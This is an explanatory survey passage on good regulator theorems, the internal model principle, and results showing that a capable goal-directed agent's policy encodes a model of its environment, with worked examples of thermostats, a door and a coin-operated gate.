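| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, in the altered version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

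A regulator that always takes action 0 produces each outcome a third of the time, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second regulator takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 2, but in state 1 picks action 0 or 2 with equal probability. It produces outcome 0 with probability 5/6 and outcome 1 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If it instead always takes action 2 in state 1, the outcome is always 0 and the entropy is zero.

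Two other rules do equally well, by holding the outcome at 1 or at 2. All three use a different action in each state, so the regulator in this version has to mirror the system, and anyone who knew its rule could work out the state from its action.

In the altered version, action 0 leads to outcome 0 whatever the state, so a regulator that always takes action 0 produces outcomes with zero entropy. A constant is still a function of the system's state, so this regulator counts as a model, although its actions carry no information about the system. A regulator that tosses a coin in state 1 to decide whether to take action 2 is equally successful but doesn't count as a model. Thobani makes the same point with a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of where the hole is.

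Even in the original version, the regulator doesn't have to calculate anything internally, because the proof assumes that it receives the system's state directly. Three wires from inputs to outputs would be enough. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a device which only copies its input could count as a model of a very complicated system.

Conant and Ashby knew that "model" could be defined in many ways, and remarked that one might seem able to make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definitions. They still concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. That conclusion would follow only if a fixed response to each situation counted as a model.

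### Information that arrives before the goal

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator a signal X instead of the state S, and changes its goal to maximizing expected utility, the average value of its outcomes. The best action then depends on the signal only through the posterior, P(S | X), which is the probability of each state given the signal. For example, the best decision about an umbrella is the same for two differently worded forecasts if both imply a 30% chance of rain. A regulator without unnecessary variation therefore acts *as if* it first calculated the posterior and then used only that to choose its action.

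Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy. When maximizing utility, one can find the best action for each signal separately, but entropy depends on the responses to all signals together, because outcomes that vary little for each signal can still vary widely across signals. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that it does. He keeps the responses to every other signal fixed and compares two actions for one signal. If they lead to different distributions of outcomes, mixing them always gives a higher entropy than using only the action with the lower entropy.

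The modulo-3 system shows why the posterior matters. Suppose that a red lamp and a blue lamp both mean the state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the regulator takes action 2 for both lamps, the outcome is 0 or 1. If it takes action 2 for red and action 1 for blue, all three outcomes occur, so distinguishing the lamps makes regulation worse.

Harwood also allows chance to affect the outcome, and drops the original proof's assumption that only one distribution of outcomes is optimal. He notes that his theorem, the original and Wentworth's version with a single signal all concern the relation between inputs and outputs, and imply only that the regulator's internal structure must be compatible with that relation.

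Wentworth's main repair does concern something inside the regulator, a memory M. The regulator first receives X and stores some of it in M. It then receives a second signal, Y, which determines which "game" it is playing, and chooses an action using only M and Y. It must act optimally in every game while storing as little information as possible. The games must also be varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game.

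Suppose X reveals whether the state is 0, 1 or 2. If the regulator will only ever be asked "Is it 0?", it can store a single bit and treat states 1 and 2 alike, but if it might also be asked "Is it 1?", it has to keep all three apart. Making it store probabilities requires more games. A signal that makes state 0 70% likely and one that makes it 80% likely lead to the same best guess, so the regulator doesn't need to distinguish them in a guessing game. It does need to if it might be offered a bet on state 0 that is worth taking only when the probability is above 75%.

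The proof uses the same reasoning. If two signals left the same memory, the regulator would respond identically to both in every game. If their posteriors differed, that response would be wrong for one of them in some game, so different posteriors require different memories. Distinguishing between signals with the same posterior never helps, so a regulator that stores as little as possible gives them the same memory. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, whatever code the system uses.

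Because the goal is uncertain, a regulator that forgets part of the posterior will do worse on some goals. The limit on storage only keeps M from containing anything else, and an observer could still recover the posterior from M without it. This result improves on the original theorem, but its conditions are demanding. The regulator has to be exactly optimal, and M could be its entire internal state rather than a separate part. If S is the present state of the environment, M contains only probabilities over possible states, with no rules for how the environment changes. Richens and colleagues use a wide range of goals in a related way to recover those rules from a policy.

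### A controller that cancels a draught

B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham developed the internal model principle in the mid-1970s, mainly for linear control systems. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) summarizes it as the claim that a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it must track. The same applies to the dynamics that generate the disturbances it must cancel.

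Suppose an open window cools a room by 5 degrees, and each unit of heating warms it by 1 degree. With *u* units of heating, the room is *e* = 5 − *u* degrees below its target. If a controller sets the heating to four times the current error *e*, the room settles where *e* = 5 − 4*e*, which is 1 degree too cold. A larger multiple would make the error smaller but could never remove it, because zero error would mean zero heating.

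An integral controller adds up past errors instead. For example, it might update the heating at each step by the rule

*u*(*t* + 1) = *u*(*t*) + 0.5*e*(*t*).

The heating starts at zero and rises to 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on towards 5, halving the error each time. When the error has gone, the controller keeps supplying 5 units. The same rule would cancel a 7-degree draught. It would also remove the error if the heater weakened so that each unit gave only 0.8 degrees, because the heating would rise to 6.25. A controller permanently set to 5 would fail in both cases.

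The integral controller has an internal model in a very limited sense. The draught is constant, so it follows the rule *d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*), and when the error is zero the stored number follows the same rule, *u*(*t* + 1) = *u*(*t*). If someone keeps opening the window wider, so that the draught grows by 1 degree per step, the two rules no longer match and the room stays 2 degrees too cold. A suitably tuned second integrator, which stores the rate of growth, would remove this error. If the draught varied as a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

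This seems to conflict with Conant and Ashby, who held that regulation by error can never be perfect. In their example, a cow's blood has to cool before an error-driven reflex warms it. The room also has to cool before the integral controller responds. But the draught follows a fixed rule, so in the long run past errors provide all the information the controller needs, and the error disappears.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a LessWrong post, derives the linear case with the Laplace transform, which turns signals and linear devices into algebraic expressions. The expressions for a constant signal and an integrator both contain the factor 1/*s*, and the error goes to zero only if the control loop contains the signal's factor. The post criticizes this result for showing only that one notion of "containing a model" is equivalent to another.

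Wonham's 2018 version applies to nonlinear systems too. It has an exosystem that generates the signals or disturbances (the window), a plant that needs controlling (the room), and a controller. There are four assumptions:

- Wherever they start, the controller and plant eventually settle into states that the exosystem's state fully determines.
- Regulation is perfect, so the error is zero once they have settled.
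- While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. This is the error-feedback assumption.
- The whole sequence of controller states would be enough to work out which state the exosystem started in. This is called detectability.

It follows that each exosystem state corresponds to a different controller state, and that the controller's states follow one another just as the exosystem's do. If two exosystem states shared a controller state, the error-feedback assumption would imply that the controller goes through the same sequence from both. This would contradict detectability, which requires the sequences to differ. Wonham also argues that error feedback needn't be a separate assumption if regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the exosystem and plant.

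The theorem's conclusion is very close to its assumptions. When a reader of Harwood's explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, Harwood replied, "That sounds about right." The remaining claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they control successfully. Harwood also notes that the correspondence runs in both directions, so the environment models the controller as much as the reverse.

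### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model is too permissive to support any claim that agents need one. His main example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame is level. He supposes that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until the changes are too small to matter and the ground becomes level. The spring's length depends one-to-one on the ground's height, so the spring's states mirror the terrain's and all of Wonham's conditions hold.

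Yet the spring's length changes with the ground only because the ground keeps pushing on it. The spring doesn't use its length to predict anything, and if we took it off the bicycle, we could learn nothing from it about the terrain ahead. The standard for success is also easy to meet here, because the ground becomes level by itself and a rigid fork would meet it too.

A defender might require the controller to keep mirroring its environment when nothing outside affects it. Thobani answers with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock also contains a regular physical process, such as the emission of radiation, that serves as a clock. One can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's position and the clock. If we group the rock's states by the wave that accompanies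 them, the groups follow the same pattern as the waves, although no wave affects the rock after the first.

Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to predict waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and we would need an infinitely long list to know which group each belongs to. This is weaker than his other reason, which is that the rock itself does nothing with the correspondence. The waves alternate, so someone who could read the clock as a count would only need to check whether it was odd or even.

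He proposes that a system has a genuine model only if an agent, which may be the controller itself, can use the model's variables to make predictions about the target and so guide its own behaviour. He also thinks some ability to run without constant input from the environment may be necessary. The integral controller is a borderline case. If its thermometer fails and it treats the error as zero, it goes on supplying 5 units, which is right as long as the draught stays the same. In effect, it uses its stored number as a prediction that nothing will change. But it cannot predict what other amounts of heating would do, so it lacks the kind of world model that matters for planning.

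### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that a model may be trivial and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator in their framework. In this framework, time moves in discrete steps and nothing is random. An observer chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

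A thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by a degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by a degree a minute while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 and on at 19, and at 20 it leaves the heater as it is. If the good temperatures are 19 to 21, the room and thermostat can cycle forever through four good situations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

The observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. Suppose it is on. After a minute of heating, the temperature must be 20 or 21. If the thermostat reads 21, it switches off, and its "off" belief allows 21. If it reads 20, it stays on, and its "on" belief allows 20. Its beliefs are vaguer than they could be, but they never rule out the actual temperature. Virgo and colleagues show that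 beliefs update consistently in this way exactly when the pair never leaves the set, so every good regulator can be interpreted this way.

The rule that heating adds a degree comes from the observer's description of the room. The thermostat doesn't contain it, and nobody could calculate it from the thermostat's policy alone. The attributed model is therefore even weaker than an encoded model. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, and that another observer could choose a different one.

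Their theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and they see little reason to take that belief seriously. A detective's beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects, and the attributed model would reflect what the detective actually knows. Many systems fall between these two, but the paper gives no measure of how trivial a model is. The paper also rejects Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

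### A steam governor and a robot without a map

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine close to a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations, since the arms and the engine continuously affect each other and no part calculates a correction. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the linkage uses it to set the valve.

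The governor is consistent with the internal model principle because it doesn't regulate perfectly. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, which requires the balls to hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its original speed, leaving a lasting difference like the one in the room whose heating was four times the error. Adding an integrator would remove this difference. The governor does show that regulation can be useful without an internal model of the load.

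The settled valve opening is a function of the load, so the governor satisfies Conant and Ashby's definition of a model without meeting their standard of success. It fails Thobani's test because the angle of the arms predicts nothing about the engine's future and the arms drop if we disconnect them. A step-by-step description of the governor would satisfy Virgo and colleagues' definition if the engine stayed within an acceptable range of speeds.

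Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots that worked without a central map and defended the approach in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation". In one robot, the lowest layer of control treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. Another layer made it wander. Brooks argued that a robot can use the world itself as a model by sensing the world again whenever it needs to.

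The avoidance layer moves the robot in a direction that is a function of the obstacles around it, which is enough for a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. The internal model principle doesn't apply, because the robot violates the error-feedback assumption: it keeps responding to new echoes even when it is in no danger of a collision. On Thobani's proposal, this layer has no model, since it makes no predictions. If the robot never hits anything, Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs to it about where the obstacles are. These beliefs change with each set of echoes but never accumulate, so they are richer than the doorstop's and much poorer than the detective's.

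Brooks's approach depends on the robot sensing its surroundings after it knows what to do. Wentworth's two rounds of information remove that possibility. Suppose a robot looks around a room, the lights go out, and then someone tells it which object to fetch. A robot that reliably goes straight to the right object, whichever one is named, must have stored where each object was.

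## Recovering a transition model from a goal-directed policy

An agent that must be able to pursue many goals may need to store more than the locations of objects. Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's responses to multi-step goals are enough to approximate the environment's whole transition function, whether or not the agent itself uses such a model.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state. It must be able to reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake. The door with two states qualifies because a push can either open or shut it, but a door that might jam permanently would not.

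The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or to take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually, with no deadline. Longer goals put several of these in order, and the goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also be an either-or, whose depth is that of its longest branch. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. If the repair usually fails, the robot should look for the engineer, so choosing well takes some knowledge of how likely each option is to succeed.

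The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which can use the whole history so far and always picks a single action without randomizing. Its failure rate over all goals of depth up to *n* must be at most δ, but its preferences don't have to be consistent. The theorem says that for *n* above 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

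The bound tightens as the goals get deeper and loosens as the failure rate rises. If P is 0.3, an optimal agent's policy determines P to within 0.01 at a goal depth of 4,201. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal agent needs a depth of 42,001 for the same accuracy. An accurate model can therefore be recovered at any failure rate below 1, provided that the rate holds for deep enough goals.

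### Ten pushes on a door

In the door example, an open door is still open after a push with probability 0.3. To recover this number from an agent's policy, a tester can set it a goal with two branches and a threshold *k*:

- push now, and later make ten pushes on an open door, of which at most *k* leave it open; or
- wait now, and later make ten pushes on an open door, of which more than *k* leave it open.

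The opening move doesn't count towards the ten. It only commits the agent to a branch, because the other branch becomes impossible. In effect, the agent bets on how often the door will stay open. The proof that these bets reveal the probability has four steps:

1. The agent can always get back to an open door. Some sequence of actions leads there from any state, and with no deadline the agent can keep trying until one works.
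2. The best chance of success in each branch therefore depends only on the 0.3. The number of pushes that leave the door open has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. To show that no cleverer policy could do better, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that returns the agent instantly to the state it needs, and find that even this wouldn't help.
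3. As the tester raises *k* from 0 to 10, "at most *k*" becomes more likely and "more than *k*" less likely. An optimal agent switches its bet at the median of the distribution, which is close to 10 × 0.3.
4. An agent with a failure rate of δ may switch somewhat early or late. But if it picks a branch with probability *u* when the other has probability *v*, then *u* must be at least (1 − δ)*v*. This keeps the switch near the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, supplies the error bound.

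Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for pushing an open door and one for the result. The opening move is one further sub-goal, so a goal with *m* attempts has depth 2*m* + 1. Ten attempts give a depth of 21.

| Threshold *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet | Failure rate of the worse bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than 2 | 0.38 |
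| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most 4 | 0.82 |

A good agent waits when *k* is 2 and pushes when *k* is 3. Nayebi gives a formula for turning such bets into an estimate:

P̂ = (1/*m*)(Σ(1 − *q*ₖ) − ½),

where *q*ₖ is the probability that the agent bets on "at most *k*", and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *m*. Here 1 − *q*ₖ is 1 for thresholds 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for the rest, so the sum is 3 and the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. The error is 0.05, well inside the theorem's bound of √(0.42/20), or about 0.145, for an optimal agent at depth 21.

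The estimate of 0.25 is a little crude, because an optimal agent would already have switched at *k* = 2 if that were the true probability. A switch at 3 fits only probabilities between about 0.26 and 0.355. Richens and colleagues prove their general bound for a simpler estimate, the switching threshold divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.3 here. The two estimates differ by half a step, which matters less when there are more attempts.

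The agent doesn't have to be optimal. With any failure rate below 0.38, it must switch at the same point, because a wrong bet at *k* = 2 would give it a higher failure rate, and every other wrong bet a higher one still. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. So the estimate is within 0.15 of the true probability even when the agent succeeds only half as often as it could.

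Rare events are harder to recover. With ten attempts, an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" for every probability below about 0.067, so it has no need to distinguish an event that happens one time in twenty from one that never happens. Impossible and certain events cause no difficulty, because an agent that bets on an impossible branch always fails.

The tester only has to read the agent's first action for each goal, without watching any pushes. A short rule like the one that handled every list of door states isn't enough, because the right bet depends on the size of the probability. The agent also can't rely on looking at the world again, as Brooks's robots did, because it must bet before it makes any of the pushes that count. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that starts out ignorant but learns quickly by experimenting after it receives a goal.

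### Goals for the next step only

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step and have a policy that determines none of the transition probabilities. If the goal is to have the door open at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve that. When it pushes a shut door, we learn that pushing is at least as likely as waiting to open it, but each of the two probabilities could still be anything from 0 to 1.

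The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same transition probabilities. Any choice is optimal there, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with any values of those probabilities. No procedure that uses only the agent's choices can rule out such an environment, so none can narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

A slightly longer goal gives more information than a next-step goal. With one attempt, at depth 3, the agent bets on whether a single push will leave an open door open, and an optimal agent's choice shows whether the probability is above or below one half. This works because the agent uses one action to bet on the effects of another. With a next-step goal, the agent takes only the action whose effects matter, so its choice can only rank the actions.

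### An experiment with imperfect agents

To try out the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each length of walk, the researchers trained 10 agents on different walks and then calculated a transition function from each agent's bets. They used a simplified algorithm, which compares the chances of unbroken runs instead of counts. The average errors for three of the training lengths were:

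| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee at that rate. Its average failure rate could still be low, so the researchers recorded the greatest depth at which this average stayed at or below 0.04. The error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does when the worst-case condition holds.

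Along each row, the error soon stops falling. Deeper goals reveal more precisely the probabilities the agent acts on, but they can't correct errors in those probabilities. A rough calculation supports this. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If a result has probability 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining error.

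These agents were model-based. Each one estimated a transition function from its walk and planned with it, although the recovery algorithm had access only to the policy. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, even when the agent is unreliable. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim that the policy of an agent built without a model must also encode one.

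### Randomized bets and hidden states

The theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes, but many trained systems do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin for every bet. The chances of the two branches add up to 1, so this agent succeeds half the time at every threshold. No policy can succeed more than twice as often, so the agent's failure rate is never above one half, even though its bets reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

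Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better branch whenever the two are far enough apart. A lemma in Nayebi shows why. The failure rate on a bet is the probability of betting wrongly multiplied by the loss from the wrong bet, which is given in the last column of the door table. If the agent's failure rate is at most 0.1, it can bet wrongly at *k* = 2 with a probability of at most 0.1/0.38, or about 26%. A tester who can see the probabilities of the agent's first actions looks for the threshold at which "at most *k*" becomes the more likely bet. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For an optimal agent and ten pushes on the door, the bound in Cifuentes is about 0.32, compared with 0.145 for a deterministic agent. Both bounds shrink as one over the square root of the number of attempts.

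The same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state. Suppose a robot can't tell whether the door is open. It can still push and wait at random, and with no deadline it will eventually have pushed an open door ten times. Each of these pushes leaves the door open with probability 0.3, as before, so the best achievable chances of success are the same and a good agent has to place the same bets.

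The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes points out that the agent can then achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, and that only the first move requires any knowledge. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. Nayebi says that recovery fails under partial observation for much the same reason, since different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, and proves results about memory instead. The two papers don't conflict, because only Cifuentes defines goals in terms of hidden states.

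### Fewer and simpler goals

An agent that meets the original condition is competent at an enormous number of goals, many of them complicated. For example, the branch "at most 3 out of 10" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the branch "more than 3" covers the other 848. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small part of this competence, roughly one either-or goal per threshold for each transition. The tester can ask even fewer questions by halving the range of possible thresholds each time, which takes about four questions for ten pushes.

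Cifuentes simplifies the goals themselves, so that each branch contains a single sequence. The agent chooses between a run of pushes that all leave the door open and a run that all shut it. A single push leaves the door open with probability 0.3, while three in a row all shut it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and four in a row with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers a run of three that shut the door to a single push that leaves it open, but prefers that single push to a run of four. Both choices are optimal only if the probability that a push leaves the door open is between about 0.276 and 0.318. This range is narrower than the one from the ten-push bets, and it requires only goals of depth 9 or less.

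For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error from such comparisons shrinks in proportion to (log *m*)/*m*, which is faster than 1/√*m*. The failure rate matters less because each extra push in a run multiplies the run's probability by a fixed factor, so the two branches soon differ by more than the permitted shortfall. However, long runs are very unlikely. Ten pushes in a row all leave the door open only about six times in a million, so a tester would need a huge number of trials to tell whether an agent came close to the best possible success rate on such a goal.

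### Average instead of worst-case failure

A limit on the worst failure rate is a severe condition, as the agents in the experiment show. Nayebi replaces it with a limit on the average, written δ̄, over randomly chosen transitions and thresholds. The agent may randomize, but this version of the theorem still requires a fully observed environment. The average error of the recovered transition function is then at most

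*t*/√*m* + δ̄/*c* + a term of order 1/*m*.

Both *t* and *c* depend on a margin γ between 0 and ½, which the tester chooses: *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The margin separates clear bets, in which the better branch has a probability of at least ½ + γ, from close ones. A wrong answer to a clear bet gives a failure rate of at least *c* on that bet, so such answers must be rare if the average failure rate is low. The agent may answer close bets either way, but only thresholds near the mean produce them. With γ = ¼, 100 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.02, the first two terms are 0.173 and 0.03.

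More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. An agent with a low average failure rate might be completely wrong about a handful of transitions, and deeper goals would only reproduce the error. With few attempts, even one wrong bet can matter. In the door example, an agent that errs only at *k* = 2 has an average failure rate of 0.38/11 (about 0.035) over the 11 thresholds, but the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Hedging does less harm. An agent that tosses a coin at both *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 still produces an estimate of 0.25, because the two half-errors cancel.

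### Competence that varies from place to place

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally reliable everywhere. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state, and prove that unless such an agent is optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for it at all depths.

Their argument is that small shortfalls multiply. Suppose the agent reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on some goal. The tester then sets a longer goal, which is to achieve the original one *N* times, returning to the start between repetitions. The agent's success rate on the longer goal is at most 0.9ᴺ times the best possible. With seven repetitions it is below half the best possible, and with 22 it is below a tenth.

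The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns a fixed depth, so this doesn't contradict it. But it undermines the hope of getting an accurate model from a mediocre agent just by setting deeper goals. In the example, the agent achieves about 35% of the best possible success rate with ten repetitions and about 0.5% with fifty. The factor 1 − δ shrinks much faster than the depth grows, so the error bound gets looser.

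The proof also assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it handles the original goal alone. A goal-conditioned policy doesn't have to, because the chain is a different goal, though it would be odd for an agent to do better on the chain. Agents without memory can fail at much smaller depths anyway. For example, if the goal is "wait while the door is open, and later push while it is open" and the door starts open, a deterministic agent without memory is certain to fail at a depth of two, because it takes the same action whenever the door is open.

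Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, which holds if the agent's bets on that transition are good enough, however badly it does elsewhere. They also use more specific bets, in which the agent chooses between exactly *r* successes in *m* attempts and exactly *r* + 1. An optimal agent switches to *r* + 1 when P rises above (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 1). In the door example, exactly 3 pushes out of 10 leave the door open with probability 0.267, compared with 0.233 for exactly 2 and 0.200 for exactly 4. The agent therefore prefers 3 to both, which places P between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, about 0.318.

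The error bound for these bets, which requires a failure rate below one half, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(*m* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For an optimal agent and ten pushes, this bound is about 0.045, less than a third of the earlier one. But the agent has less room for error. A wrong choice between 2 and 3 loses only 0.125, so the right choice is guaranteed only if the failure rate is below that. With the "at most" bets, any failure rate below 0.38 was low enough. The second term also stays the same however many attempts there are, so with P at 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the earlier bound is tighter after about 300 attempts.

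Lu and colleagues tested this on ten agents in another random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They report a bound of 0.67% at *n* = 100, compared with 5.31% from the older formula. Some of this gap probably arises because *n* is the number of attempts in their formula and the goal depth in the older one. Putting 100 into both makes the older bound about 1.4 times too large. The recovered probabilities were much more accurate for transitions that passed their test than for the rest, whose errors stayed high at every depth.

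In another experiment, a maze of 625 cells had a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent found near-optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, this one planned with an explicit model estimated from samples, so the test identified which parts of a known model were accurate.

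### What the tester has to supply

The algorithm in Lu and colleagues needs a transition's true probability as an input to certify that transition. It computes which probabilities would make the agent's bets good enough, and issues a certificate if the true one is among them. The tester must therefore already know the true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as an audit of the agent. The algorithm also uses only the agent's opening moves, so it can't show whether the agent would carry out the branch it chose.

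This step is necessary because an incompetent agent can behave just like a competent one in a different world. Suppose an agent in the door example switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 1. In the real environment this is a bad mistake, with a failure rate of 0.82, but the same bets would be optimal if the door stayed open after only one push in ten. Someone who assumed the agent was competent would therefore infer that the door stays open with a probability near 0.1 instead of 0.3.

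Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent's failure rate is above some γ on every goal in a set, there is always a false model of the environment in which its failure rate on those goals is at most δ, where δ < γ. At least one transition probability in the false model is wrong by more than (γ − δ)V*/((2 − δ)*n*), where V* is the best possible success rate. This lower bound is often small (about 0.017 when γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V* = 0.8 and *n* = 10), but the actual error can be much larger, as the door example shows.

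The theorem in Richens and colleagues has the same dependence, although their recovery algorithm takes only the policy as data. The failure rate on these bets depends on the best possible success rate, which in turn depends on the probability the tester wants to find. To check the agent's competence on the bets, a tester would have to push the door many times, and could then estimate that probability by counting how often the door stayed open. The tester could instead extrapolate from the agent's record on other goals. This doesn't affect the theorem's claim about necessity, which is that if an agent meets the standard, its policy encodes the model, whether or not anyone has checked the agent's competence.

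The tester also supplies the list of states. If the list contains only "open" and "shut", the method returns probabilities for those two and nothing about the hinges, even if the agent tracks how rusty they are. The tester supplies the goals too, in a form the agent accepts as input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning calculates a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their algorithm calculates the model from a policy and its goals.

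Richens and colleagues also describe a version in which the tester doesn't need to know how well the agent performs in the real environment. It assumes instead that the agent's choices are close to optimal according to its own model, and the same algorithm then returns that model, even if the model is wrong. If the agent that switched at *k* = 1 believed that doors rarely stay open, the algorithm would recover that belief. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

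## Which behaviours require causal knowledge or memory

Richens and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that always sees the true state of an environment whose rules never change. An agent that can't see everything may also need to remember what happened earlier, and an agent whose environment can change may need to know what causes what. In both cases researchers have proved which situations a competent system must tell apart, but not how it does so.

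### Histories with different futures

Suppose a gate opens on every third coin and otherwise stays shut. A system receives a sequence of coins and pauses, and after each one it must output whether the gate opens. If it has received no coins or one coin, the gate stays shut on the next coin. But if two more coins arrive, the second opens the gate only if the system had already received one. A system in the same internal state after both histories would respond identically to the same later events, so it would be wrong after one of them. It therefore needs separate states for zero coins and one coin, and by the same argument a third state for two coins. Three coins return the gate to its starting condition, so the system can treat three like zero.

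John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in the late 1950s. Two input histories are equivalent if the task requires the same outputs after both, whatever inputs follow. A machine that reads one input at a time needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories. If there are finitely many classes, some machine can do the task with exactly one state per class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. If there are infinitely many, no finite machine can do the task. For example, no finite machine can determine whether a sequence of arbitrary length contains as many coins as pauses, because each possible surplus of coins forms its own class.

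The theorem assumes perfect answers and an environment without chance.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi proves a version for agents that make mistakes in an uncertain environment, where they receive observations instead of the true state. Each test is a bet that specifies a sequence of actions and a set of results that count as "yes". The agent first reports "yes" or "no", which has no effect on the environment. The environment then runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if its report was right.

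Suppose the gate is now unreliable. A coin opens it with probability 0.9 if two coins have gone in since it last opened, and with probability 0.1 if only one has. The gate looks the same in both cases, and the agent must bet on whether one more coin will open it. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet "yes" with the same probability *q* in each. It then bets wrongly with probability 1 − *q* after two coins and *q* after one, which averages to 1/2 for any *q*. A wrong bet succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, a failure rate of 1 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.89, so the agent's average failure rate is 0.44. If an agent's average is lower than this, its memory must differ between the two histories.

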